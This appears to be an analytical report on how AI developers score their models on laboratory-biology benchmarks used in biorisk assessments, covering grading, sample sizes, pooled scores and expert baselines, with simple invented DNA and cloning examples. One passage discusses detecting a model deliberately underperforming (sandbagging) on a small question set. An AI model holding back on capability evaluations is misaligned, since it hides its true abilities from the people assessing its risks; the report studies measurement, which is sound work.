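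If both companies used the same 108 questions, Grok 4.5 got 94 right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 47. To explain the whole gap, a single cause would have to account for 47 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 61 misses, or 77 percent. That is a large share for one cause, so several may be contributing.

A prompt that asks a model to name a mistake is often easier to answer than one that asks for the fix. In the strawberry example, a model that answers "the student should not have used warm water" has found the mistake, but to give the fix it must also know that the right liquid is ice-cold alcohol. A prompt may also tell the model to name only one mistake. This limit makes the test harder if the grader would accept any list containing the right answer, but it helps the model avoid losing marks if the grader would reject lists. OpenAI has not said whether it sets such a limit.

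A lenient grader would accept a vague answer that points to the right step, or a different change that might also work. OpenAI's free-text version of ProtocolQA may underestimate its models. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's other free-text test of laboratory troubleshooting, Astra scored 48.44 percent, well above the expert threshold of 36.4 percent. Experts evidently find ProtocolQA easier, since their threshold there is 54 percent, yet Astra did worse on it. Perhaps the models write reasonable answers that don't meet the ProtocolQA grader's criteria. The expert results show that a good part of the test is answerable under OpenAI's marking, but not that anybody could reach 87 percent.

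**Tools.** The protocols in ProtocolQA are public, so a model with web search might find the original and compare it line by line with the version in the question. xAI calls both ProtocolQA and the bioinformatics test "open-ended and tool-using biology tasks", but it reports tool access only for the bioinformatics test. OpenAI's one published comparison suggests that searching made little difference in early 2025, when deep research scored 28 percent with browsing and 27 percent without. Models have become much better at using search since then, so this result is weak evidence about Grok 4.5.

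**Exposure in training.** FutureHouse released the public questions and their answers in July 2024, and the main training data for Grok 4.5 runs to January 2026. A model that had memorized the correct options could write them out without seeing them, so converting the questions to free text offers no protection. The same risk applies to OpenAI's models. OpenAI argued that contamination had little effect because deep research did about equally well with and without browsing. But that comparison only tests whether the model looked up answers during the test. Anything learned in training would have helped in both conditions. FutureHouse's private questions would be a better check.

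Grok 4.5 may be better at troubleshooting than GPT-5.6 Sol, but xAI's and OpenAI's results on another test give no reason to think it is twice as good at diagnosing failed experiments. On virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, Grok 4.5 scored 65.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5 percent. If the companies ran that test in the same way, Grok's lead was 10 points, compared with 43.5 points on ProtocolQA. They may not have, because OpenAI requires the model to select every true statement and no false ones, and xAI does not describe its scoring.

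A difference in reasoning effort is a less likely cause. xAI ran Grok 4.5 at high effort, its highest setting. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 at several effort levels. For the August update, OpenAI said it runs capability tests at maximum effort.

The prompt and the grader seem the most likely main causes of the gap, because xAI's prompt asks for something different and marking rules can affect almost every answer on a free-text test. But neither company has published enough to settle the question. The most direct check would be to give both models the same prompt and have one grader mark all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. An easier check would be for each company to mark the other's existing answers. If OpenAI's grader accepted most of Grok's answers, the remaining explanations would be prompts, tools, training and ability. If it rejected half of them, grading would account for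 much of the gap.

Until somebody does this, xAI's 87.0 percent is not evidence that Grok 4.5 has passed OpenAI's 54 percent threshold. OpenAI's lower scores are not evidence that its models would be less helpful to a novice either.

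## Sequence manipulation and cloning scenarios: small sets and pooled scores

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.2 percent on SeqQA and 75.8 percent on CloningScenarios, above the human baseline on both. OpenAI published CloningScenarios scores for o1-preview in 2024. For Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, xAI combined both subsets and ProtocolQA into one score. These results are hard to compare because CloningScenarios has too few questions to distinguish models unless they differ greatly, and because xAI's combined score is compatible with almost any result on the cloning questions.

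### What the questions involve

SeqQA questions follow templates, with a new DNA or protein sequence filled in each time. An invented example, much shorter than a real one, shows the kind of work:

> The DNA sequence CCATGGCTTGGAAATAAGC contains the code for a very short protein. What is the protein's third amino acid?

Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and most groups stand for one amino acid, a building block of proteins. The starting letter determines how the sequence divides into groups, which is called the reading frame. Proteins normally start at ATG, so the solver has to find those letters and divide the sequence from there: ATG, GCT, TGG, AAA, TAA. The third group, TGG, stands for tryptophan, and the last is a stop signal. Someone who starts from the first letter instead gets CCA, TGG, CTT and wrongly answers leucine.

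To copy this whole stretch of DNA, a biologist needs one primer that matches its beginning and another that matches the opposite strand at its end. The two strands run in opposite directions, and A pairs with T and C with G, so the solver must replace each of the last eight letters, AAATAAGC, with its partner and reverse the order, which gives GCTTATTT. A primer made with only one of these steps looks reasonable but fails. Real primers are usually about 20 letters long.

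Both examples require little biology but exact handling of long strings of letters, which is difficult for language models. On the LABBench2 version of the test, Laurent and colleagues found that models did worst when they had to pick out a particular piece of a longer sequence, as in primer design, and better when they judged a sequence as a whole. A total score can hide such gaps. SeqQA2 has 20 types of question with 20 variants each, so a model could fail three types completely, answer everything else correctly and still score 85 percent. Anthropic published only a total for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original SeqQA, so the model's 85.2 percent could reflect similar accuracy across all question types, or nearly perfect accuracy on most types and poor accuracy on a few.

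CloningScenarios strings several such operations together. Many of its questions involve a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Here is an invented one at the level of a first laboratory course:

> A plasmid is 5,000 letters long. A student cuts it with an enzyme at positions 400 and 1,600 and replaces the piece between the cuts with a 900-letter gene for a fluorescent protein. The gene can go in forwards or backwards. To check which way it went in, the student cuts the new plasmid with a second enzyme, which cuts the original plasmid only at position 3,000 and cuts the gene once, 200 letters from its start. How long will the DNA fragments be if the gene went in forwards?

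The student took out 1,200 letters and put in 900, so the new ring has 4,700. Everything after the gene has moved 300 letters towards the start, so the old position 3,000 is now 2,700. If the gene is forwards, the other cut is at 600 and the pieces are 2,100 and 2,600 letters long. If the gene is backwards, the other cut is at 1,100 and the pieces are 1,600 and 3,100 letters long, which makes this result a natural wrong option for a multiple-choice list.

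A mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong, so a solver who gets each of five steps right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets the final answer right only 59 percent of the time. The real questions are longer than this example. Planned Obsolescence, a blog that examined the evidence on o1-preview a month after the model's release, reported that experts typically needed specialized software and 10 to 60 minutes per question, and still got only 60 percent right. Random guessing would get 20 percent right.

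### Published scores

| Model | Date | SeqQA | CloningScenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | – | 39.4% |
| o1-mini, before and after safety measures | September 2024 | – | 39.4% and 39.4% |
| o1-preview, before and after safety measures | September 2024 | – | 39.4% and 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Nearing the human baseline | Nearing the human baseline |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | At or above the human baseline | At or above the human baseline |
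| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 85.2% | 75.8% |

The 2024 scores come from OpenAI's *o1 system card*. OpenAI had each model answer every question 32 times and scored the most common answer. This removes occasional errors, but does not help when the model usually makes the same mistake on a question.

Four of the five scores are identical. Planned Obsolescence suggests this is somewhat unlikely to be chance and raises the possibility of a measurement fault. With 33 questions, 39.4 percent is 13 correct answers and 36.4 percent is 12. If five equally good models had each taken a separate 33-question test, four or more would have tied less than 1 percent of the time. But they all took the same test, and voting makes each model's answers more stable, so ties are more likely. If the models agreed on 27 questions and each had an even chance of getting each of the other six right, four or more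 would tie about 6 percent of the time. The coincidence is still odd, but it is weak evidence of a fault.

OpenAI concluded that o1-preview and o1-mini did about as well as GPT-4o on CloningScenarios, although they did clearly better on ProtocolQA. It used the two subsets as an early indicator of laboratory skill while developing hands-on tests.

Anthropic charted the scores for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and described them only by comparison with human performance. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave exact figures, which correspond to 511 correct answers out of 600 on SeqQA and 25 out of 33 on CloningScenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored 90.7 percent on multiple-choice ProtocolQA, or 98 out of 108.

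Anthropic also put ten solved examples in the prompt for all three subsets, but it does not say where they came from. This matters more for CloningScenarios than for a large set, because CloningScenarios has only 33 public questions. If Anthropic had set aside ten of them as examples, 23 would have remained, and no number of correct answers out of 23 gives 75.8 percent. Anthropic probably scored all 33, and either took the examples from somewhere else or used some questions as examples for others.

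xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has no LAB-Bench results, so it provides no baseline for judging later Grok models on sequences or cloning. It instead covers virology questions, multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to weapons, and BioLP-Bench, in which a model looks for errors in laboratory protocols. On BioLP-Bench, the version of Grok 4 for software developers scored 47 percent, compared with 38.4 percent for human experts.

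### What 33 questions can show

The margins of error below show how much the three sets differ. They are for a 95 percent confidence interval and use the standard error formula from the previous section.

| Subset | Public questions | Value of one question | Margin at a score of 60% | Margin at a score of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | 0.2 points | ±4 points | ±3 points |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 0.9 points | ±9 points | ±7 points |
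| CloningScenarios | 33 | 3.0 points | ±17 points | ±12 points |

The margin of error for SeqQA is probably too narrow. The formula treats the 600 questions as independent, but a model that can't design primers will fail most of the primer questions. The set therefore gives a precise estimate for the types of question it contains and a rougher one for sequence work in general.

On CloningScenarios, o1-preview scored 36.4 percent, with a range of 20 to 53 percent. The low end is the score for guessing, and the high end is not far below the experts' 60 percent. Planned Obsolescence noted that an older Claude 3.5 model had scored about 50 percent on the subset, apparently better than o1-preview. The gap is only four or five questions, which could easily be due to chance.

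Claude Opus 4.5 is a closer case. It answered 25 questions correctly, while the human score of 60 percent corresponds to about 20. The usual formula gives the model a range of 61 to 90 percent, with the lower end just above the human score. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives 59 to 87 percent, which includes the human score. Claude Opus 4.5 is probably better than the experts were at questions of this kind, but a difference of five questions is weak evidence for that, even before considering the weaknesses of the human score.

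Large differences between models are still detectable. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 13 more questions correctly than the safety-trained o1-preview, a difference of 39 percentage points with a margin of error of about 22. The two companies prompted their models differently, but prompting is unlikely to explain the whole difference. When two models both score around 60 percent, a gap smaller than about 24 points, or eight questions, could plausibly be due to chance. As with ProtocolQA, the true threshold is probably somewhat lower.

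Choosing the best of several runs can also raise a score on a small set. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.5, saved at different points in training, and wrote that many of its dangerous-capability results come from "whichever snapshot scored highest". It does not say whether the LAB-Bench results are among them. If four equally good snapshots typically differed from their average by two questions, the best of them would be expected to score about two questions above that average. That would add about six points on the small set but only 0.3 points on SeqQA.

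The small set also limits Anthropic's check for hidden ability in Claude Opus 4.6. Even if weakening the model's internal patterns only turned wrong answers into right ones, six answers would have to change in one run for the result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. One run could therefore fail to detect that the model was holding back by about 15 points. Repeated runs would make the check more sensitive.

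At a score of 60 percent, it would take about 370 questions to cut the margin of error from 17 points to 5. A set of that size is unlikely, because questions that take an expert up to an hour to answer are hard to write and check. Adding FutureHouse's eight private questions would only cut the margin to 15 points. CloningQA in LABBench2 has only 14 tasks and a margin of about 26 points at 60 percent, so it is even less suited to ranking models with similar scores.

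### xAI's pooled score

xAI reported scores of 71.1 percent for Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and 80.7 percent for Grok 4.6 the following month on the multiple-choice questions it calls "practical". Both cards describe the questions in a single sentence, without giving their number or the method for combining the subsets. The "practical" questions could be all of ProtocolQA, SeqQA and CloningScenarios, or a selection from them.

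Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, xAI revised it and listed a corrected result for "LAB". This is almost certainly the Legal Agent Benchmark, which the card shortens to LAB, so there is no reason to think the biology score changed.

The method of combining the subsets matters because their sizes are so unequal. If xAI used all the public questions and counted each one equally, the total would be 741 questions and the score would be

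pooled score = (600 × SeqQA + 108 × ProtocolQA + 33 × CloningScenarios) / 741

SeqQA then has 81 percent of the weight, ProtocolQA 15 percent and CloningScenarios 4 percent. If xAI instead took the plain average of the three subset scores, each would have a third. Two invented models show how far apart the results can be:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 90% | 86% |
| ProtocolQA | 80% | 86% |
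| CloningScenarios | 40% | 94% |
| Pooled by question | 86% | 86% |
| Plain average of subsets | 70% | 89% |

Model A scores well below the experts on cloning and Model B scores far above them, but the two models tie when every question counts equally. When each question set counts equally instead, their scores are 19 points apart.

By the same arithmetic, Grok 4.6's 80.7 percent reveals little about each subset. If it is the share of all 741 questions answered correctly, Grok 4.6 got 598 right and 143 wrong. ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios have 141 questions between them, so Grok 4.6 could have missed all of those and scored 99.7 percent on SeqQA, or answered them all correctly and scored 76 percent on SeqQA. Neither extreme is believable, but the pooled score is consistent with both. If 80.7 percent is instead a plain average of the three subset scores, it is more informative, because no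 subset score can be below 42 percent.

The 9.6-point rise from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 is just as ambiguous. If the score pools all the questions, the rise would represent 71 more correct answers, with a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. CloningScenarios could account for at most 33 of those answers, so the model must have improved on sequences, protocols or both. If the score is a plain average of the test scores, nine or ten more correct answers on cloning would produce almost the whole rise with no change on the other tests. The margin would then be about 8 points, and the rise would be barely distinguishable from chance.

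Both pooled scores are possible with 741 questions, but this is hardly evidence that the pooled set had that many, because about three quarters of all percentages with one decimal place are also possible. The percentages were a better clue to the size of xAI's open-ended test in the previous section.

### Comparing the pooled score with Anthropic's scores

Grok 4.6's 80.7 percent is a pooled score that includes both SeqQA and CloningScenarios, so it is not comparable to Claude Opus 4.5's separate scores of 85.2 percent on SeqQA and 75.8 percent on CloningScenarios. The comparison with CloningScenarios is worse, since cloning questions may make up only 4 percent of the pooled set. The SeqQA comparison favors Claude and the CloningScenarios comparison favors Grok, but neither is evidence about which model is better.

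Anthropic published all three subset scores, so they can be pooled for comparison with xAI's score. With each question counted equally, Claude Opus 4.5 got 634 of 741 right, or 85.6 percent. The plain average of its subset scores is 83.9 percent. Grok 4.6 is 4.9 points below the first figure and 3.2 points below the second. If xAI pooled by question, the gap is slightly larger than the margin of error of about 4 points. If it used a plain average, the margin is about 7 points and the gap could easily be chance. So even on the generous assumption that the companies asked the same questions in the same way, whether the gap exceeds the margin of error depends on a weighting that xAI has not disclosed.

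That assumption is doubtful because Anthropic used ten solved examples and no bioinformatics tools, while xAI doesn't describe the prompt or the tools for its multiple-choice questions. Access to code or sequence software could make a large difference to scores on SeqQA, which probably dominates the pooled score.

xAI could remove most of the uncertainty about each Grok model by publishing six numbers: how many questions it used from each subset, and how many of those the model answered correctly. Anyone could then calculate separate scores, apply either weighting and work out the margins of error. xAI would not need to release any questions or answers, since the benchmark is already public. To make the separate scores comparable with Anthropic's, xAI would also have to state whether it used the standard public questions, how many examples and attempts it gave the model, which tools the model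 had, and whether "Insufficient information" counted as a wrong answer.

Separate scores would also be more useful for judging risk. If xAI pooled by question, its score mostly measures how accurately a model handles DNA sequences, which ordinary laboratory software already does well. Troubleshooting, which OpenAI considers one of the main obstacles for a novice, would carry only 15 percent of the weight. A 20-point drop in Grok's troubleshooting score would then lower its pooled score by only 3 points.

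## Figure and table reading: from risk evidence to a general capability score

By February 2026, Anthropic had moved FigQA from the biology risk chapter of its system cards to the general capabilities chapter, after reporting it in both chapters of one card. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the best Claude score rose from 69.2 to 89.0 percent, passing the 77 percent that Anthropic cites for human experts. The test setup also affects the scores. When Anthropic retested Claude Opus 4.6 with new tools and a new grader, the model's score fell from just above the human figure to just below it.

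### Reading a figure

A FigQA question comes with a figure from a biology paper, often one with several panels. An invented question shows the kind of work:

> Panel D of a figure shows the growth of four yeast strains. Each strain has a pale bar for growth at 25 °C and a dark bar for growth at 37 °C. Which strain loses the largest share of its growth at the higher temperature?

Suppose the bars fall from 80 to 60 for strain 1, from 40 to 20 for strain 2, from 90 to 50 for strain 3 and from 30 to 21 for strain 4. The answer is strain 2, which loses half its growth. Strain 3 has the biggest drop in height but loses only 44 percent, so it is a tempting wrong option. The bars aren't labeled with numbers, so the solver has to find the right panel, match the shades to the temperatures and estimate each height from the axis. Someone who reads strain 2's dark bar as 25 instead of 20 will calculate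 a loss of 38 percent and pick strain 3.

This question requires almost no biology, so its connection to weapons is less obvious than that of a question about a failed protocol. Still, Anthropic argues that such skills can help both useful science and misuse, which is plausible because biologists publish many results only as graphs or images, and a novice might show a model a picture of a failed experiment. But FigQA uses finished figures from papers, which are usually much clearer than a beginner's photograph.

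FigQA may also measure general chart reading more than anything specific to biology. Anthropic tested the same models on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from papers in eight scientific fields. With tools, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 14.3 points on CharXiv and 13.9 points on FigQA. These similar gains are weak evidence, since a stronger model tends to do better on most things, but they fit Anthropic's decision to report FigQA next to other image tests.

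### From one chapter to the other

Claude models did not meet Anthropic's old criterion of human-level scores on all four subsets because of FigQA. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 was "substantially below" the human baseline on FigQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the baseline on three of the four subsets, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The exception was almost certainly FigQA, because Anthropic later reported a FigQA score of 63.7 percent for the model.

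The move to the capabilities chapter, which Anthropic maintained in its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, could have changed which version of a model the score describes. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot on all its automated biology risk tests, including SeqQA and CloningScenarios, and some of those snapshots had no safety training. In the capabilities chapter, Anthropic normally reports the released model's score. The FigQA score is the same in both chapters, so this difference probably didn't affect it, but reporting the highest snapshot score could make a risk score higher than a capability score for the same model.

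### Scores and conditions

The table gives the FigQA scores that Anthropic has stated as numbers, with the date of the card each comes from. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each appear twice because Anthropic tested them again for later cards.

| Model | Card | Without tools | With tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 52.3% | 63.7% | Image cropping |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 54.9% | 69.2% | Image cropping |
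| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 56.6% | 69.4% | Image cropping |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 58.0% | 78.3% | Image cropping |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 58.5% | 75.1% | Image cropping and Python |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 59.3% | 76.7% | Image cropping and Python |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 79.7% | 89.0% | Image cropping and Python |

The cropping tool lets a model zoom in on part of the figure, which helps when a panel is small. The Python tools let it run code on the image, for example to measure the height of a bar. The February and April scores are averages over five runs.

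The "without tools" condition was not always the same. In November, Anthropic turned off extended reasoning as well as image cropping for the runs without tools. When the model could crop images, it also had a budget of 32,768 tokens for reasoning (a token is a short piece of text). The 14.3-point rise for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore combines the effects of reasoning and cropping.

The February scores help to separate the effect of cropping from that of extended reasoning, because Anthropic then used maximum reasoning effort both with and without the cropping tool. The tool raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 12.8 points. Without tools, the model scored only 1.7 points higher than it had in November without extended reasoning. Most of the November rise therefore probably came from cropping. The model's main difficulty seems to have been making out detail in the figures, which longer reasoning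 did little to fix.

In November, Anthropic observed that stronger models gained more from tools and reasoning. Claude Mythos Preview does not fit that pattern when gains are measured in points. Tools added 9.3 points to its score, compared with 16.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same tests. But Claude Mythos Preview made fewer errors without tools, so it had less room to improve. Tools removed 46 percent of its errors and 40 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's.

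Claude Mythos Preview also scored above the human figure without tools, at 79.7 percent. If Anthropic used the 181 public questions, the margin of error on that score is about 6 points, so the result does not establish that the model is better than the experts. With tools, the model scored 89.0 percent, which is 12 points above the human figure and has a margin of error of about 5 points. That lead is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, though the human figure is also uncertain.

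### One model, two scores

For the April card, Anthropic made three changes to its image tests:

- It added the Python tools to the cropping tool.
- It replaced the grader, Claude Sonnet 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The old grader sometimes produced badly formatted marks, especially after a model had used tools at length, and this had lowered scores.
- It let the grader see the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Anthropic found that this had a negligible effect on FigQA.

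Anthropic then retested its earlier models under the new conditions. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 points higher than in February, which is about one question out of 181. With tools, it scored 3.2 points lower, or about six questions.

Anthropic does not explain the 3.2-point drop, which is surprising because a more reliable grader and better tools should both have raised the score. The extra tools may have given the model more ways to make mistakes. Chance could also explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. Suppose the model always got 60 percent of the questions right, always got 10 percent wrong and had a 60 percent chance on each of the others. Two five-run averages would then differ by more than about 2.5 points only one time in 20. If the model's answers varied more between runs, a 3.2-point difference would be more likely to occur by chance.

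The change is small, but it reverses the comparison with people. In February, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 "now surpasses expert humans", based on a lead of 1.3 points. In April, the same model was 1.9 points behind. It would therefore have met the FigQA part of the old risk criterion in February but not in April.

The grading change had a larger effect on CharXiv. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.5 percent in February and 61.5 percent in April. New tools cannot explain this drop because the model used none, and Anthropic notes that this model does noticeably worse on CharXiv when the grader can see its reasoning. A grading detail can therefore change a score by several points, even when every question has a fixed correct answer.

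Mixing the February and April scores distorts comparisons between models. LLM Stats' *FigQA*, a public leaderboard, ranks Claude Mythos Preview (89.0 percent) directly above Claude Opus 4.6 (78.3 percent, its February score), a gap of 10.7 points. The gap was 13.9 points when Anthropic tested both models under the same setup. Claude Sonnet 4.6's April score is slightly below Opus 4.6's February score and slightly above Opus 4.6's April score, but neither difference is large enough to rank the two models.

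### Scores after April

A later summary of Anthropic's results, longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 yet another FigQA score, 74.0 percent, and lists 78.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. It does not give the tool settings. The improvement is 4.6 points in this comparison, but it would be only 0.3 points using the score from Claude Opus 4.6's own system card.

The score of 74.0 percent is close to Claude Opus 4.6's April score with tools, but that does not prove that the model had tools this time. The summary also lists a score of 69.0 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items in screenshots. That is between the model's April scores of 57.7 percent without tools and 83.1 percent with them, which suggests that Anthropic had changed the setup again.

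By September 2026, Anthropic's list of image tests no longer included FigQA. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* used another test, Chartography, to compare how well models read charts. Chartography scores cannot extend the FigQA series because the questions are different.

### Other developers and TableQA

The only model on the leaderboard from a company other than Anthropic is xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 34.0 percent. LLM Stats does not list the tools, the prompt or the number of runs for that score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same autumn, scored 52.3 percent without tools or extended reasoning. The 18-point gap is too large for chance, but it could reflect differences in setup. If FigQA questions have four substantive options, as ProtocolQA questions do, blind guessing would score 25 percent. A score not far above that could mean that Grok was poor at reading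 figures or that it received the images in a form it could not read well.

xAI's later pooled scores do not help, since they cover protocols, sequences and cloning. OpenAI's published results from LAB-Bench are also for text questions. Until another developer publishes a FigQA score with its conditions, the subset is mainly useful for comparing Claude models with each other.

The Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI results compared here include no TableQA scores, which would help to explain the FigQA results. A table prints its values, so a model can read them directly (40 and 20 in the yeast example) instead of estimating them from the height of a bar. A model that did well on TableQA and badly on FigQA would probably understand the data but have trouble seeing the marks. If it did badly on both, the problem would more likely be in its reasoning.

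### What the risk chapters leave out

The last FigQA score in Anthropic's biology risk chapters is 69.2 percent, from November 2025. Someone who read only those chapters would conclude that Claude was still worse than human experts at reading figures. Anthropic reported the first score above the human experts' score three months later in the capabilities chapter, where it also reported the much larger jump to 89.0 percent in April.

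The omission matters because FigQA was the only one of the four subsets on which Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below people. Claude Mythos Preview would therefore very likely have met the old criterion in full, and it would have cleared the FigQA part by a wide margin when it had tools. This is an inference, because Anthropic did not publish Mythos Preview's scores on the other three subsets.

As with Claude Opus 4.6, meeting the criterion would probably not have changed Anthropic's decisions. In the April card, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models but judged its risk profile for known chemical and biological weapons "effectively similar".

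The capabilities chapter describes FigQA as a test of visual reasoning, so a reader may not realize that Anthropic once made human-level FigQA performance part of a risk threshold. LLM Stats, by contrast, describes FigQA as a measure of skills "relevant to bioweapons development", which overstates what questions about ordinary biology figures can measure.

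## Human baselines and the thresholds built on them

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5 percent on OpenAI's free-text version of ProtocolQA. That is below OpenAI's expert threshold of 54 percent but above the 42 percent OpenAI had earlier reported for the median expert. Both human figures come from the same 19 scientists, so whether a model beats the experts depends on how the developer summarizes their scores. It also depends on who the experts were and whether they saw answer options.

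### FutureHouse's human scores

Anthropic compares its models with the human scores that FutureHouse published with the benchmark. FutureHouse had PhD-level biologists answer the multiple-choice questions, and they could use any tool they had except AI chatbots. The table compares their scores with those of Claude Opus 4.5, the last model for which Anthropic published results on all four subsets.

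| Subset | Human score | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 79% | 90.7% |
| FigQA | 77% | 69.2% |
| CloningScenarios | 60% | 75.8% |
| SeqQA | Below 85.2% | 85.2% |

The human score on SeqQA must be below 85.2 percent because Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 beat it.

The biologists had better tools than Anthropic's models, which had no search or DNA software. But scores also depend on effort, and the models have the advantage there because they attempt the last question as thoroughly as the first. A biologist may give up on a question that takes half an hour.

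### A low bar on cloning

Rodriques wrote that the questions in FutureHouse's CloningScenarios were so laborious that the human test-takers often did not think them worth their time. He warned that the human score "may be unreasonably low" for trained molecular biologists, and that human baselines might stop making sense for harder tasks.

In a hypothetical case, a biologist gives up on 10 of 40 cloning questions and gets 24 of the other 30 right. Accuracy counts the abandoned questions as wrong, so the score is 60 percent. If the biologist had attempted all 40 with the same success rate, the score would have been 80 percent.

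Laurent and colleagues wrote in 2026 that models had surpassed the human level on CloningScenarios, and repeated the caveats about the human score in the same sentence. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, likewise found that the top models beat the reported expert score on this subset without any tools. He put different benchmarks on one scale with the formula

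normalized score = (model accuracy − expert accuracy) / (1 − expert accuracy)

A score of 0 means the model is level with the experts, and 1 means it answers everything correctly. Against the published human score of 60 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 gets 0.40 on CloningScenarios, well above the experts. If biologists who tried every question would have scored 80 percent, the model's score drops to −0.21, below theirs.

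A human baseline that is too low does less harm in a risk assessment than in a claim about scientific ability. Anthropic used LAB-Bench to rule out danger, so if the baseline is too low, a model can exceed it before it is dangerous, which is an error on the side of caution. For someone who wants to know whether a model can replace a molecular biologist, the same baseline makes the model look better than it is.

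### OpenAI's 19 scientists

FutureHouse's human baseline of 79 percent cannot serve as a baseline for the free-text version of ProtocolQA, because answer options help both people and models. OpenAI therefore collected its own from 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of wet-lab experience.

OpenAI describes this group in the same words in its cards for o3 and o4-mini, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't say in any of them whether the scientists could search the web, how long they had, or whether each of them answered all 108 questions. At five minutes a question, the full set would take nine hours. If OpenAI divided the questions among the scientists to save time, some scientists may have received easier questions, which would make any ranking of the 19 less reliable.

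OpenAI has used three measures to summarize expert scores on its biology tests:

- The **median** is the score of the middle expert when all of them are ranked.
- The **80th percentile** is the score that about 80 percent of the experts do not exceed. Among 19 people, it is close to the score of the fourth-best.
- The **consensus** is the score the group would get if it voted on every question and handed in the most common answer.

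OpenAI defines consensus in the GPT-5.6 card, though for a different test, as "treating the most common expert response to each question as correct". Taken literally, that would always give the experts a score of 100 percent. OpenAI presumably means that it took the most common response as the group's answer and checked it against the answer key.

The three measures can be far apart. Suppose five experts answer ten questions, and a tick marks a correct answer:

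| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | 70% |
| Expert B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 60% |
| Expert C | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 50% |
| Expert D | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 40% |
| Expert E | – | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | 30% |
| Group vote | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 80% |

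The median is 50 percent, which is expert C's score. The 80th percentile is 60 percent, because four of the five experts scored 60 percent or less. The consensus score is 80 percent, because three of the five experts answered correctly on each of the first eight questions. On question 9, expert A was right, but the other four all gave the same wrong answer and outvoted A. The consensus score is higher than the best individual score because the experts make their mistakes on different questions.

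The consensus score can also be the lowest of the three. If two specialists each answer nine of ten questions correctly, and the other three experts get only the three easiest right and all give the same wrong answers to the rest, the 80th percentile is 90 percent and the consensus score is 30 percent.

Voting is also harder to apply to free text. In the strawberry example, one scientist might write "use cold ethanol", another "chill the alcohol first" and a third "don't add water". Someone has to decide whether these are one answer or three before counting the votes. OpenAI has not explained how it did this for ProtocolQA, if it did.

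### The relabeling of 54 percent

OpenAI has changed how it describes the 54 percent figure but not the figure itself. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives both a consensus and a median for the 19 scientists, as does *ChatGPT agent*, the company's system card for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software to carry out tasks. The later cards give only one human figure.

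| Date | System card | What OpenAI called 54% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Consensus | 42% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Consensus | 42% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Consensus | Not given |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 80th percentile | Not given |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 80th percentile | Not given |

OpenAI did not explain the change in either of the last two cards. It does not treat the terms as synonyms. In its o1 card of December 2024, OpenAI reported a median of 57 percent and a consensus of 80 percent on its multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In April 2025, it gave 63 percent as the 80th percentile on that test.

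The new label may be a correction, since OpenAI corrected at least one other label of this kind in the GPT-5.6 card. In May, OpenAI called 22.1 percent the median score of expert virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting questions. In July it called the same number the mean, which matches the passage from SecureBio's paper that Ho and Berg quote.

The new ProtocolQA label could instead be a mistake. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI replaced the 22.1 percent baseline with 31 percent, its estimate of the virologists' 80th percentile, and someone might have changed the ProtocolQA label to match. But OpenAI kept the consensus label on the tacit-knowledge test, so it did not rename everything. Both measures could also happen to equal 54 percent.

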